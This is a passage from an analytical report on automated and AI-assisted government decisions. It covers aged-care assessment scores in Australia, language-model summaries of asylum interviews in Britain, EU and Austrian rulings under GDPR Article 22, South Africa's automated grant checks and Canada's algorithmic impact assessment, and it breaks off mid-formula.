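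In June 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) describes this as a possible reversal of one of the government's main reforms. The bill would let assessors change a result that they consider inaccurate in their clinical judgement (HelloCare, 2026). It would also require notices to older people to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to ask for a new assessment.

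That last right would help people who accepted a low level because they saw no point in objecting. It would also add to the queue, which had about 113,000 people in it in October 2025. If a tenth of the people assessed in a year came back, assessors would have to do about 20,000 extra interviews, and people waiting for their first assessment would wait longer.

The Greens, One Nation and the independent senator David Pocock supported the bill, and the governing Labor Party voted against it. The Nationals say the government suddenly announced it would allow changes in "extenuating circumstances", which they see as a concession to pressure. According to the petition for human decisions, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

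In an interim report in late November, a Senate committee also called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm, according to Yesil (2026) in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The committee found that flawed scoring severely delays care and raises costs. Yesil writes that older people are ending up in hospital before the support they need arrives.

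Other parts of the programme contribute to the same harm. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher prices, the structure of older people's fees and over-reliance on hardship applications, and concludes that together these are often "accelerating decline". The petition cites a television investigation that found more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care that assessors had approved. Those deaths came before the algorithm set anyone's funding. They are evidence of a shortage that an override could not have ended. The shortage also makes a wrong priority category more dangerous.

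By June 2026 the government had launched a rapid review of the algorithm, with little publicity. It has since announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. The independent reviewers could measure how often the algorithm's results differ from clinicians' judgement, which the Ombudsman did not do. They could draw a random sample of, say, 400 recent assessments and ask two experienced clinicians to assess each person separately, without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the algorithm in 20 per cent of cases, the true rate among all recent assessments would probably be between 16 and 24 per cent.

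The reviewers would also learn how often the two clinicians disagreed with each other. If they differed in a third of cases, the government's argument for a uniform rule would be stronger than its critics acknowledge. If they nearly always agreed, and the algorithm gave people with fast-moving diseases less than either clinician did, the department would know which rules to change and which people to contact first.

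## Language models in British asylum casework

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools that run on a language model. One summarises a claimant's interview, and the other answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Neither produces a score. A British caseworker, unlike an Australian aged-care assessor, may reject anything the software writes, but must first notice that something is wrong or missing.

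### What the caseworker receives

An asylum decision depends heavily on the interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker weighs this account against the other evidence and the ministry's policy notes on the claimant's country, then grants or refuses protection.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript into a short document. Asylum Policy Search is a chat window in which the caseworker asks a question and gets a summary of relevant passages from the country notes. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, points out in *Automating the hostile environment* that those notes are themselves summaries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, also by Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

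In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to parliament, Norris (2026) states that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding. Yet the main benefit the ministry reports is that caseworkers spend less time on transcripts and country notes. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. That goes slightly too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. But the ministry has not published any record of which pages caseworkers read, so nobody outside it can tell how much time they saved by skipping pages.

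### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested the tools between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It tested the summaries in two eight-week phases, with 60 caseworkers using them in the first and 45 in the second. Each phase had a comparison group of 15. The policy-search pilot compared 50 users with 30 other caseworkers. The ministry chose offices by availability, so they may not be typical.

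| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue to use the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubted its accuracy | 23% "not fully confident" | 5% "not confident" |

The 23 minutes saved by using a summary were 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers reported these times themselves. The survey percentages for the summaries are also weak evidence because they are based on only 26 people, so 23 per cent is six people. Only 11 of the 26 thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

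Technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had information missing. The other results therefore cover only the 91 per cent that passed, and the 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time. If a specialist needed longer than that to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the pilot saved no staff time overall.

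The ministry also sampled decisions from both groups and marked them with Calibre, its quality-assurance system. A similar share of each group's decisions passed, and the ministry concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions.

The pilot of the summaries was too small to support that conclusion. According to *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent borders inspector, Calibre marks in the year to October 2025 show that about 6 per cent of sampled decisions probably had the wrong outcome. If the summaries had doubled that rate to 12 per cent, the pilot would have had at best an even chance of distinguishing the increase from luck, even if assessors had marked all 429 logged cases. They would have found about 40 wrong decisions among the 334 cases with a summary and 6 among the 95 without.

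Calibre is also a questionable measure. Tuckett describes a separate internal review of 47 decisions to grant asylum, in which 37 lacked sufficient evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. This was only one small review, but its result is far from 6 per cent.

No assessor mentioned the summarisation tool when giving reasons for failing a decision. This is weak reassurance, because an assessor who saw that a caseworker had overlooked a fact would probably record only the oversight, not knowing that the summary had left the fact out. The interviewed users said the summaries had not influenced them, but the professionals in the European recruitment and lending experiment were poor judges of their own reliance on a model.

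The published evaluation did not establish whether decisions were right, whether more refusals were overturned on appeal or what claimants experienced. Appeals would have been hard to follow because, after a change of casework system, the ministry could no longer tell its decision-making units how their appeals had ended. However, a special unit reviews some refusals before a hearing, and 74 per cent of those it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed. The ministry could have checked whether cases from the pilot were among them.

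### The national rollout

All asylum caseworkers got policy search in July 2025 and the summaries on 27 April 2026. An MP asked about error rates earlier that April, and Norris replied a week before the summaries launched, giving the figures from the 2024 pilots.

In the inspector's survey of July 2025, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used policy search and 38 had used AI tools other than the two approved ones. Inspectors found evidence of Copilot and ChatGPT use in decision letters and interviews, although the ministry does not allow Copilot for such work. Managers said they had dealt with these instances.

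A judge found that one asylum refusal relied on a country note that did not exist, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*. The claimant, a Moroccan woman, said she had fled forced child marriage and years of violence. The refusal letter cited the note, dated July 2021, as evidence that Morocco would protect her. It is unclear whether a language model invented the note and, if so, which one.

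Between April and July 2026, the ministry's specialists checked 203 of the summaries written since the launch and failed 45 of them, or 22 per cent. They then gave a second review to 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample. Open Rights Group contrasts both figures with the pilot's 9 per cent, but they measure different things. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new marking form scores whether a summary includes the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score there cannot make it fail. A summary fails only if it contradicts the transcript too much or is useless for getting to know the case.

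Open Rights Group also objects that the 203 checks covered only about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate of first-stage failures is probably between 16 and 28 per cent, however many summaries the tool wrote, so the low percentage matters less than it seems. The more serious change is that caseworkers now receive every summary, whereas specialists in the pilot removed faulty ones before anyone used them.

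Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate was anywhere near that of the sample, there must have been many more bad summaries that caseworkers either did not notice or did not report. The specialist testing of policy search that Norris described in April had ended by August.

The tools have not visibly sped up the system. Open Rights Group calculates that the ministry made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision grew by 29 per cent. Staffing and priorities also affect output, so these figures do not establish that the tools slowed decisions, but they do show that saving minutes on one task does not necessarily make decisions quicker.

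### Secrecy and the legal challenge

Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI. It has not published the instructions it gives the model and has released its data protection assessments only with redactions. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the information regulator, allows it to withhold further material about how it evaluated the pilots. Every asylum caseworker now has access to the tools, but the Home Office plans no independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

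Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that the ministry is probably acting unlawfully by not following the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI safely. It adds that the ministry may breach data protection law if claimants cannot correct false summaries of what they said, and may not have met its duty to consider equality. The ministry says its equality assessments show compliance. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a judgment, but it gives refused claimants arguments to use in court if they can first find out that a caseworker used the tools on their case.

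### Why a missing fact is hard to notice

Suppose a woman says early in her asylum interview that she never reported her husband's violence to the police, and twenty pages later in the transcript she explains that his brother commands the local station. A language model's summary includes the first statement but omits the explanation. The statement is true, but a caseworker who relies on the summary may refuse her claim on the grounds that she could have asked the police for protection.

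Errors in a summary are harder to catch than errors in a risk score. A wrong score sometimes looks wrong, for example when a family with a long file gets the lowest risk category. Researchers can also recalculate it, as they did in Allegheny County. With no formula to rerun, a caseworker can check a summary only by reading the transcript, which is the work the summary was meant to shorten. Even an invented country note is easier to catch, because somebody can look for it and fail to find it.

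Johari (2026) explains that a search tool shows existing passages, while a generative model writes new ones, shaped by its training data and instructions. The model may also have to select facts before anyone knows which ones matter. For example, a brother's job becomes decisive only when the caseworker considers whether the police would protect the claimant. If the model has left out the job and the policy search then leaves out a passage about officers who shield their relatives, the caseworker will not see that a relevant fact is missing.

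Small rates of omission add up over a long interview. If a claim depends on ten facts and the model has a 98 per cent chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one summary in five would omit at least one of those facts. At 99.5 per cent per fact, about one summary in twenty would.

A current model would probably come closer to the second figure. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, so neither the pilot's 9 per cent nor the later 22 per cent reflects current performance. Omissions may be harder to eliminate than false statements, however. When Illingworth tried four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, the errors had gone but the omissions remained, though this was an informal test on another subject. Better summaries would also make caseworkers less likely to look for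 the remaining gaps, because of the same automation bias that affects how they use scores.

The pilot summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left them out to keep the software simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved. References would help a caseworker check what the summary includes. The software could also mark every transcript passage that the summary does not reflect, to show what was left out.

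Officials who have met the claimant can also rely on their own memory as a safeguard. In the inspector's survey, 73 per cent of caseworkers said that in their unit the interviewer always or often decides the case too. But 42 per cent of caseworkers left within a year, and a colleague who takes over a case has no memory of the interview. That colleague still has full authority over the outcome, but if they read only the summary, they decide the case on facts the language model selected and cannot correct omissions they do not know about.

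### Complex cases in a Canadian agency

The Canadian child-welfare study by Moon and colleagues, published in April 2026, tested a language model against human readers on 6,031 caseworker notes from 100 closed cases. For each note, the researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small model that runs on an agency's own computers, whether the family was working on an activity in its plan. One researcher answered the same question by hand for every note and consulted agency staff about unclear ones.

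They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two readers would reach by chance. If *p* is the share of notes on which they agree and *c* the share expected by chance,

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa was 0.604 for cases that lasted up to 145 days and 0.402 for those that lasted 233 to 387 days. If chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, these values correspond to overall agreement of about 80 and 70 per cent.

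The individual notes were about as long in both groups, so their length does not explain the difference. Longer cases involved more courts, outside services and children living away from home, and the longest ones often developed problems that nobody had foreseen in the plan. So the model was least reliable for families in the most complicated situations. It also had to summarise each note and then answer from the summary, as a hurried caseworker might, so the study cannot separate bad summaries from bad judgements. A stronger model would probably do better, but an average over easy and hard cases could still hide where it fails.

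### Deciding the same cases from the file and from the summary

The Home Office could test its summaries on closed cases, where a mistake would harm nobody. It might choose 400 at random and give each case to four caseworkers who do not know the original outcome. Two would work from the full file without a summary. The third would get the summary in place of the transcript, and the fourth would get both and work under normal time pressure.

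Two caseworkers need to read the full file because caseworkers disagree even when they read the same material. Suppose these two reach different outcomes in 60 cases (15 per cent), and the caseworker who has only the summary differs from the first full-file reader in 84 (21 per cent). The summary then accounts for about six percentage points of disagreement, with a margin of error of about five points. If the fourth caseworker, who has both documents, disagrees no more often than the full-file readers do with each other, the ministry's claim that its staff still consider all the evidence becomes much more credible.

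The ministry would have to compare outcomes case by case. The 84 differences might be 42 people whom only the full-file reader would protect and 42 whom only the summary reader would. Both readers would then grant the same share of claims, and a comparison of averages like the one in the pilot would show no effect. The ministry would also need to count the two kinds of mistake separately, because a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution.

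Each caseworker should also list the facts that decided the case. Reviewers could then check whether the summary included the facts that readers of the full file relied on. This would reveal omissions even when everybody reached the same outcome, perhaps because other strong evidence settled the case. The sample should include extra cases with interpreters, accounts of trauma or unusual grounds for asylum, since 400 ordinary cases would contain too few of each to measure.

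A decision based on the full file can also be wrong. Inspectors found that some caseworkers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts. Someone who reads the whole file still cannot learn what a claimant was never allowed to say. Decisions that judges later overturned would provide an outside check, although people who appeal are not typical of everyone refused.

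Claimants are best placed to spot what is missing. The ministry could show a sample of them their summaries, with an interpreter and a lawyer present, and ask what is wrong or left out. If it did this when claimants correct the interview record, caseworkers could still add the missing facts before deciding.

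## When the law treats a score as the decision

A British asylum caseworker who relies on a language model's summary still signs the decision, as does a Dutch official who rules on a flagged claim. Whether the signature makes it a human decision is also a legal question. EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and since December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has counted some scores as such decisions, even where a person had the final say.

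### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU read it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. Article 22 covers fixed calculations as well as trained models, so it makes no difference here whether logistic regression counts as AI.

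A computer may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public agencies will normally need a law, because they rarely have a contract with a claimant, and someone who depends on a benefit is hardly free to refuse consent. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law could authorise.

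For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires at least that the person can get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures". The CJEU held that these must include the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods and steps to prevent errors and discrimination. Parliament therefore cannot let an agency automate its refusals without providing these safeguards. Article 22 also sets tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

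### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision.

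The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, because the preamble says that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A calculated probability can therefore be a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its score automatically. The score also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is already the decision.

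The judges also considered a narrower reading, under which only the bank's refusal would count as the decision. SCHUFA would then fall outside Article 22 and would not owe OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might owe it to her but could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The broad reading closes this gap by placing the duty on SCHUFA, which has the information.

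The CJEU did not rule that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German provision on scoring is an adequate authorisation. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts about this.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that a score is less obviously a decision than a refusal of credit is, and that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders behave. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another looks at their payslips and refuses 60. Under the court's test, the same score, calculated in the same way, would oddly be a decision at the first bank and perhaps not at the second, and the company that produced it might not know how each bank uses it. The judgment gives no percentage at which a score becomes decisive.

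It also leaves open how far the idea extends to scores that only select people for a check. A score from Amsterdam's welfare model could lead to investigators visiting someone's home, which is arguably a "measure" with a significant effect even if an official later approves the benefit. The one-day delay that Britain's welfare department describes for most legitimate claimants would be a weaker case.

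### The Austrian jobseeker score

Austria's courts have applied the judgment to a public agency. The Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing a program in 2016 to estimate jobseekers' prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that AMS wanted to make counselling more efficient and employment programmes more effective. The program calculates how likely a person is to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It uses ten facts, including age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments and care duties, but does not consider motivation, debt, addiction or housing. It sorts people into groups with high, medium and low prospects.

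Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and then decide on the group themselves. People placed in the low-prospects group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training, as PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* explains. *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reported that the program gave lower scores to women and disabled people and was very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law. AMS planned to make the program compulsory for advisers from January 2021.

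In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited this unless AMS could show a legal basis. It accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that outsiders could not enforce them against AMS. It also feared that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. Four months later the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban because the advisers made the decisions.

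The authority appealed, and the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still largely determine the group. The lower court had never established how advisers used the score in practice, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back.

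In SCHUFA, one organisation held the information behind OQ's score and another made the final decision. AMS both calculated the score and used it, so it could have explained the result in any case. The Austrian court nonetheless extended the SCHUFA test to AMS, which means that an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by building its own model instead of buying scores.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also found that the employment service law was clear enough to let AMS process jobseekers' data, including relevant health data, to assess their prospects. But the law did not authorise automated decisions. If the score turned out to be decisive, AMS would need another legal basis or have to stop.

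On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time after examining the advisers' role. PPC Land lists what persuaded the court. An interview came before every assessment, and advisers were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score where their own judgement differed. They could see an explanation of each result and ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite advisers' corrections, and managers tracked how often advisers made them. Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman in each office.

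These safeguards are better than those in Polish job centres, where clerks hardly ever changed a profile. But AMS had never introduced its planned compulsory use of the system, so the court was mostly judging a written plan and a pilot. It found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive, but nobody could yet have observed what they would do after two years of compulsory use, with many people waiting to be seen. Tracking corrections cannot by itself show whether advisers correct the right cases. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

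### What makes human involvement meaningful

Regulators had set out what they expect of human review before these rulings. Joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation and to consider factors the system left out. In guidance from 2025, the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also covers working conditions, since a reviewer with too little time or a confusing screen may be unable to intervene properly.

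A reviewer needs authority, competence, information and time, and can hardly protect anyone without all four. Australian aged-care assessors have the competence but no authority to change a funding level. The Dutch officials who checked flagged childcare claims had the authority but could not see what had raised the score.

AMS did well on the first three. None of the safeguards PPC Land reports sets a minimum interview length, although the data protection authority had raised this concern. Time is the easiest of the four to measure and the most expensive to provide. If an adviser has ten minutes for each jobseeker and needs eight to record the agreed plan, two remain for questioning the score, whatever the guidelines require.

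Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed these rules and put the regulators' idea into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful.

The Act also lifts most of the prohibition. An organisation with an ordinary legal ground for using someone's data may now let a computer make significant decisions about them, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. It must tell people about such decisions and give them a way to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British agency therefore has less reason than an Austrian one to pretend that an official decides, which could make agencies more honest about their use of automation. But human review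 then comes after the decision instead of before it, so people have to notice a mistake and object before anyone looks at their case, and some of those who most need help will not.

The European Commission has proposed a smaller change to the EU's version. Its "Digital Omnibus" of November 2025, a package of amendments to several digital laws, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders and insurers would gain more from this than public agencies, which would still need an authorising law.

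The proposal is far from adoption. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the GDPR part of the package had not yet reached the final negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states. In its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected the two to negotiate for at least two to three years.

### The explanation a person can demand

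If a score counts as an automated decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another case from Austria made the meaning of this phrase clearer in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as too low. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*.

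The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. It cannot just send her a complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

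Suppose an agency tells a jobseeker that the program rated her prospects as low based on her age group, education, work history and a recorded health impairment, and that it would have rated them as medium without the impairment. If the record stems from a back injury that healed two years ago, she knows what to contest. The formula would not have helped her, and a statement that the program "considers health and other factors" would not have shown her that this entry lowered her rating.

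Such an explanation is less useful to someone whose data are correct. A woman can learn from it that she would have scored higher as a man, but not whether the program underestimates women. Finding that out requires comparing the scores with what later happened to men and women, and only the agency has the data to do this.

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to reveal more because its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that national law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, according to a copy of the press release in Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that wants to keep something confidential has to show it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that this can happen in closed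 proceedings, so a judge may see the weights while the person affected never does. A public agency that buys a model should ensure its contract lets it see and explain the weights before a court asks for them.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for cases in which a person makes the decision. Someone harmed by the decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the official decided on the basis of the system's output and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, even if the official was genuinely involved.

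In other respects Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR. It covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Because the Act does not cover systems that only follow fixed rules written by people, someone harmed by a faulty formula could not rely on Article 86, though they might rely on the GDPR. Rijo reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for the listed systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on a system's high-risk status, people may in practice have to wait until then to use it.

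### SyRI and the right to privacy

Dutch judges stopped a scoring system without relying on Article 22. SyRI combined data from different government bodies to predict who was likely to commit social security fraud, without any concrete suspicion. On 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague held that SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, the court ruled this way because the government gave too little insight into how the risk model worked and offered no safeguards to compensate, so citizens could not check whether the model discriminated.

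The court did not have to decide whether a SyRI risk report was a "decision", because the privacy argument can apply even to a system that only selects people for investigation. The argument also let civil-society groups challenge the whole scheme, even though few of the people in its files could have known they were there. Its weakness is that a government may be able to fix the legal defect by disclosing more, although a model that everyone can inspect may still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

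An earlier Dutch ruling concerned AERIUS, software that did a plain calculation. The authorities used it to work out how much nitrogen a farm or building project would deposit on protected nature, and hence whether the project needed a permit. In May 2017 the Council of State held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such calculations, completely, in good time and on their own initiative. Jurgen Goossens, a law professor quoted by Tilburg University, recalls that the minister could not explain the system herself. The duty to publish goes further than a right to ask for an explanation, because it also helps people who do not know there is something to ask about.

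### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Software checks applicants against government records, such as tax and unemployment insurance, and against bank data on how much money came into their accounts. Anyone who received more than R624 in the month does not qualify. Under regulations of April 2022, the bank result overrode the other records when they conflicted, and people could apply only online.

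The bank check shows how much money arrived but not why. If a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy a school uniform for a niece, the software counts it as income and refuses the grant. Under the rules at the time, she could not submit new evidence on appeal. Roberts (2026) explains in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the appeal repeated the same kind of checks. The two organisations that sued the government say that 99 per cent of appeals fail. A second run of the same check on the same data would agree with the first even if both were wrong, so this failure rate does not prove that the agency's first decisions are nearly always right.

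In January 2025 the High Court of South Africa in Pretoria ruled for the two organisations in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). It held that "income" means regular money from work or investments, which excludes one-off gifts and money that someone holds for others, and that "financial support" means support to which a person has a right. The court found it unreasonable to make poor people apply only online, when many have no smartphone, and rejected safeguards meant to keep eligible people out to save money. It allowed the form to ask about gifts and donations, as long as officials disregard what is not income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the court also struck down the rules authorising the automated bank and database checks.

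Gaffley attributes a drastic fall in the number of recipients to the new digital procedure. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month when the 2022 regulations came in. But applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the software approved 69 per cent of applicants both before and after, so fewer people got the grant because fewer applied. The online-only rule may have kept many away, but the same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which could have discouraged others.

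The checks may still have been wrong about many of those who did apply. The High Court of South Africa cites evidence, submitted by the applicants in the court case, from a university research unit. The unit estimated in 2021 that about 35 per cent of eligible people (4.5 million of 13 million) faced wrongful rejection. It inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. It did not count actual mistakes, but the estimate is high enough that the government should have counted them.

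The treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income for a grant of this size. It warned that the changes the court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The government estimated that 18.3 million people have incomes below the limit. Paying all of them R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year, so the higher figure presumably includes the increases in the grant and the income limit that the court called for. Even R81 billion is more than double what the grant costs now. A court can reject hidden barriers as a way of saving money, but parliament would still have to find the money or openly set stricter conditions.

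The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal in the SRD grant case on 25 August 2026, and one judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled three months later. About 8 million people receive the grant, and a planned permanent income support policy has to wait for the judgment.

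### What a court can repair

These cases took years. OQ complained to the Hesse regulator in October 2018. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, and her case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden. Austria's dispute lasted five years. The South African organisations sued in July 2023. Someone who needs R370 for food this month gains little from a ruling three years from now, unless the agency also pays the arrears.

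Courts can nevertheless do things that an agency is unlikely to do to itself. They can stop a system, as in The Hague, or demand that parliament authorise it. They can force a company to show its method to a judge, and declare that an agency has misread the word "income" in millions of cases.

The agency has to put such a ruling into effect. It alone can search its files for everyone else affected by the same mistake, including those who never appealed, and pass the corrections to other bodies that copied the data. It also has to keep the evidence. Goossens points out that a judge needs to know which decision rule and which data the computer used on the day of the decision. If the model has since changed and nobody stored the old version, even the agency cannot reconstruct why it refused someone.

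The agency must also provide the reviewers. In March 2023, 14 million South Africans applied for the grant and the agency approved 8.3 million. Spending ten minutes on each of the other 5.7 million applications would have taken officials 950,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 500 full-time staff. The agency could reduce this work by setting the software to count deposits as income only if they recur from month to month, and by asking applicants to explain any other large payment before refusing them. Officials would then review the cases where the answer was unclear, and the woman with the R700 for a school uniform could say what it was for while she was still applying.

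## Canada's algorithmic impact assessment and its visa system

Canada's federal government tries to act before an automated system harms someone, whereas courts usually examine such a system only afterwards. Before a department uses software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, it must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the department has to provide, including whether a person must make the final decision.

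A minister launched the directive requiring this questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The secretariat supports the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that new systems have had to comply since April 2020, and that the government amended the directive in 2021, 2023 and June 2025.

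The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any "system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses for an administrative decision or a related assessment, including fixed rules that staff have written. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that partial automation counts, even if an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the directive's requirements, as European agencies sometimes can, by arguing that its formula is not AI or that an official signs the result.

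### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 risk questions, divided into six areas and worth up to 169 points in total.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions are about safeguards and give a mitigation score of up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these, and data quality, procedural fairness and privacy for the other 67. A department that reaches 80 per cent of the maximum may deduct 15 per cent from its raw risk score. With *r* risk points and *m* mitigation points, the result is

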